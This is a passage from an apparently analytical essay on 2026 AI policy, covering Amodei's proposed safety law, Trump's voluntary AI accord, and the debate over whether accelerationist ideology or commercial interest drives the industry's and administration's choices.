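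Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would bind his own company. It would require safety assessments before training, outside audits, and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

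A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligent AI could exceed human abilities. Brockman had paid for a campaign against strict regulation a few months earlier, and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The break-in, his employees' protests and the public mood could each have influenced him in those months, but outsiders can't tell which did, or whether he had ever opposed limits on superintelligence.

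Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. OpenAI released two new ones by late November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that agreement among executives had not yet slowed the race much. They don't prove that the September statements were false, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

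People were still using accelerationist arguments. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. He also said that the proposed rules would let the largest companies keep competitors out of the market. Both objections repeat claims that Jezos, bayeslord and Andreessen had made years earlier, but he may also have had a commercial motive, because his company makes AI videos and rules that favour the largest developers could hurt it.

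### Trump's accord

Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, but on 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and have board members review the results. The accord is one page long and voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), "self-policing".

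Officials have since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a new task force on AI. Clayton has said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting.

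The administration has opposed binding limits on the speed of AI development but accepted some supervision, which a strict accelerationist would see little need for. This is closer to what a business-friendly government would do under pressure than to what Andreessen's Manifesto advocates. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, so the pressure may have been electoral. But public opinion can't explain why he stopped at a voluntary agreement, since most voters worried about AI and wanted more regulation.

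### Conviction or interest

In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Chris Hyams (2026), a former head of the job site Indeed, argues that ideology drives these decisions. He calls accelerationism the "chief article of faith" among key leaders of the industry and the administration. He thinks they talk about China because saying "delay is murder" would lose them votes, and he points to the chip sales as proof that they don't believe what they say about China. Hyams too has a stake in the debate, since he sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI guardrails.

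His account explains why accelerationism's wealthy followers didn't promote it during the election, which the theory of legitimation doesn't. If accelerationism served mainly to make self-interest look respectable, they should have promoted it. Leading the Future talked instead about innovation, a national framework and protecting workers and families. These followers may well believe in accelerationism and have left it out of their advertisements because it is unpopular. Or profit may have been enough to motivate them without it.

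Others also attribute the calls for a slowdown to commercial interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may be a poor sales pitch. Amodei published his November essay eleven days after Anthropic went public and raised $81.3 billion, when investors had good reason to listen. It is hard to say whether this timing supports the commercial explanation, since caution might reassure some shareholders and a delayed product might alarm others.

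OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to frontier models and need enormous sums to build them. Yet OpenAI's president funded the campaign for light regulation, while Anthropic and its chief executive funded the campaign's opponents. Commercial interest alone can't explain this difference, unless Anthropic expects strict rules to hurt its rivals more, as Le Pogam suspects. Otherwise, its leaders' beliefs about risk are a plausible reason. That would show that beliefs affect what companies do, though these are the beliefs of accelerationism's opponents.

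Andreessen's donations are easier to explain by financial interest. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to oppose critics of cryptocurrency and support its allies. Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in cryptocurrency and was one of Fairshake's largest donors, so the firm had already used the same tactics for an industry in which nobody was warning of human extinction. The firm's investments could explain both campaigns, as could the general dislike of regulation expressed throughout the Manifesto. A low estimate of the risk from AI could explain only the donations to Leading the Future.
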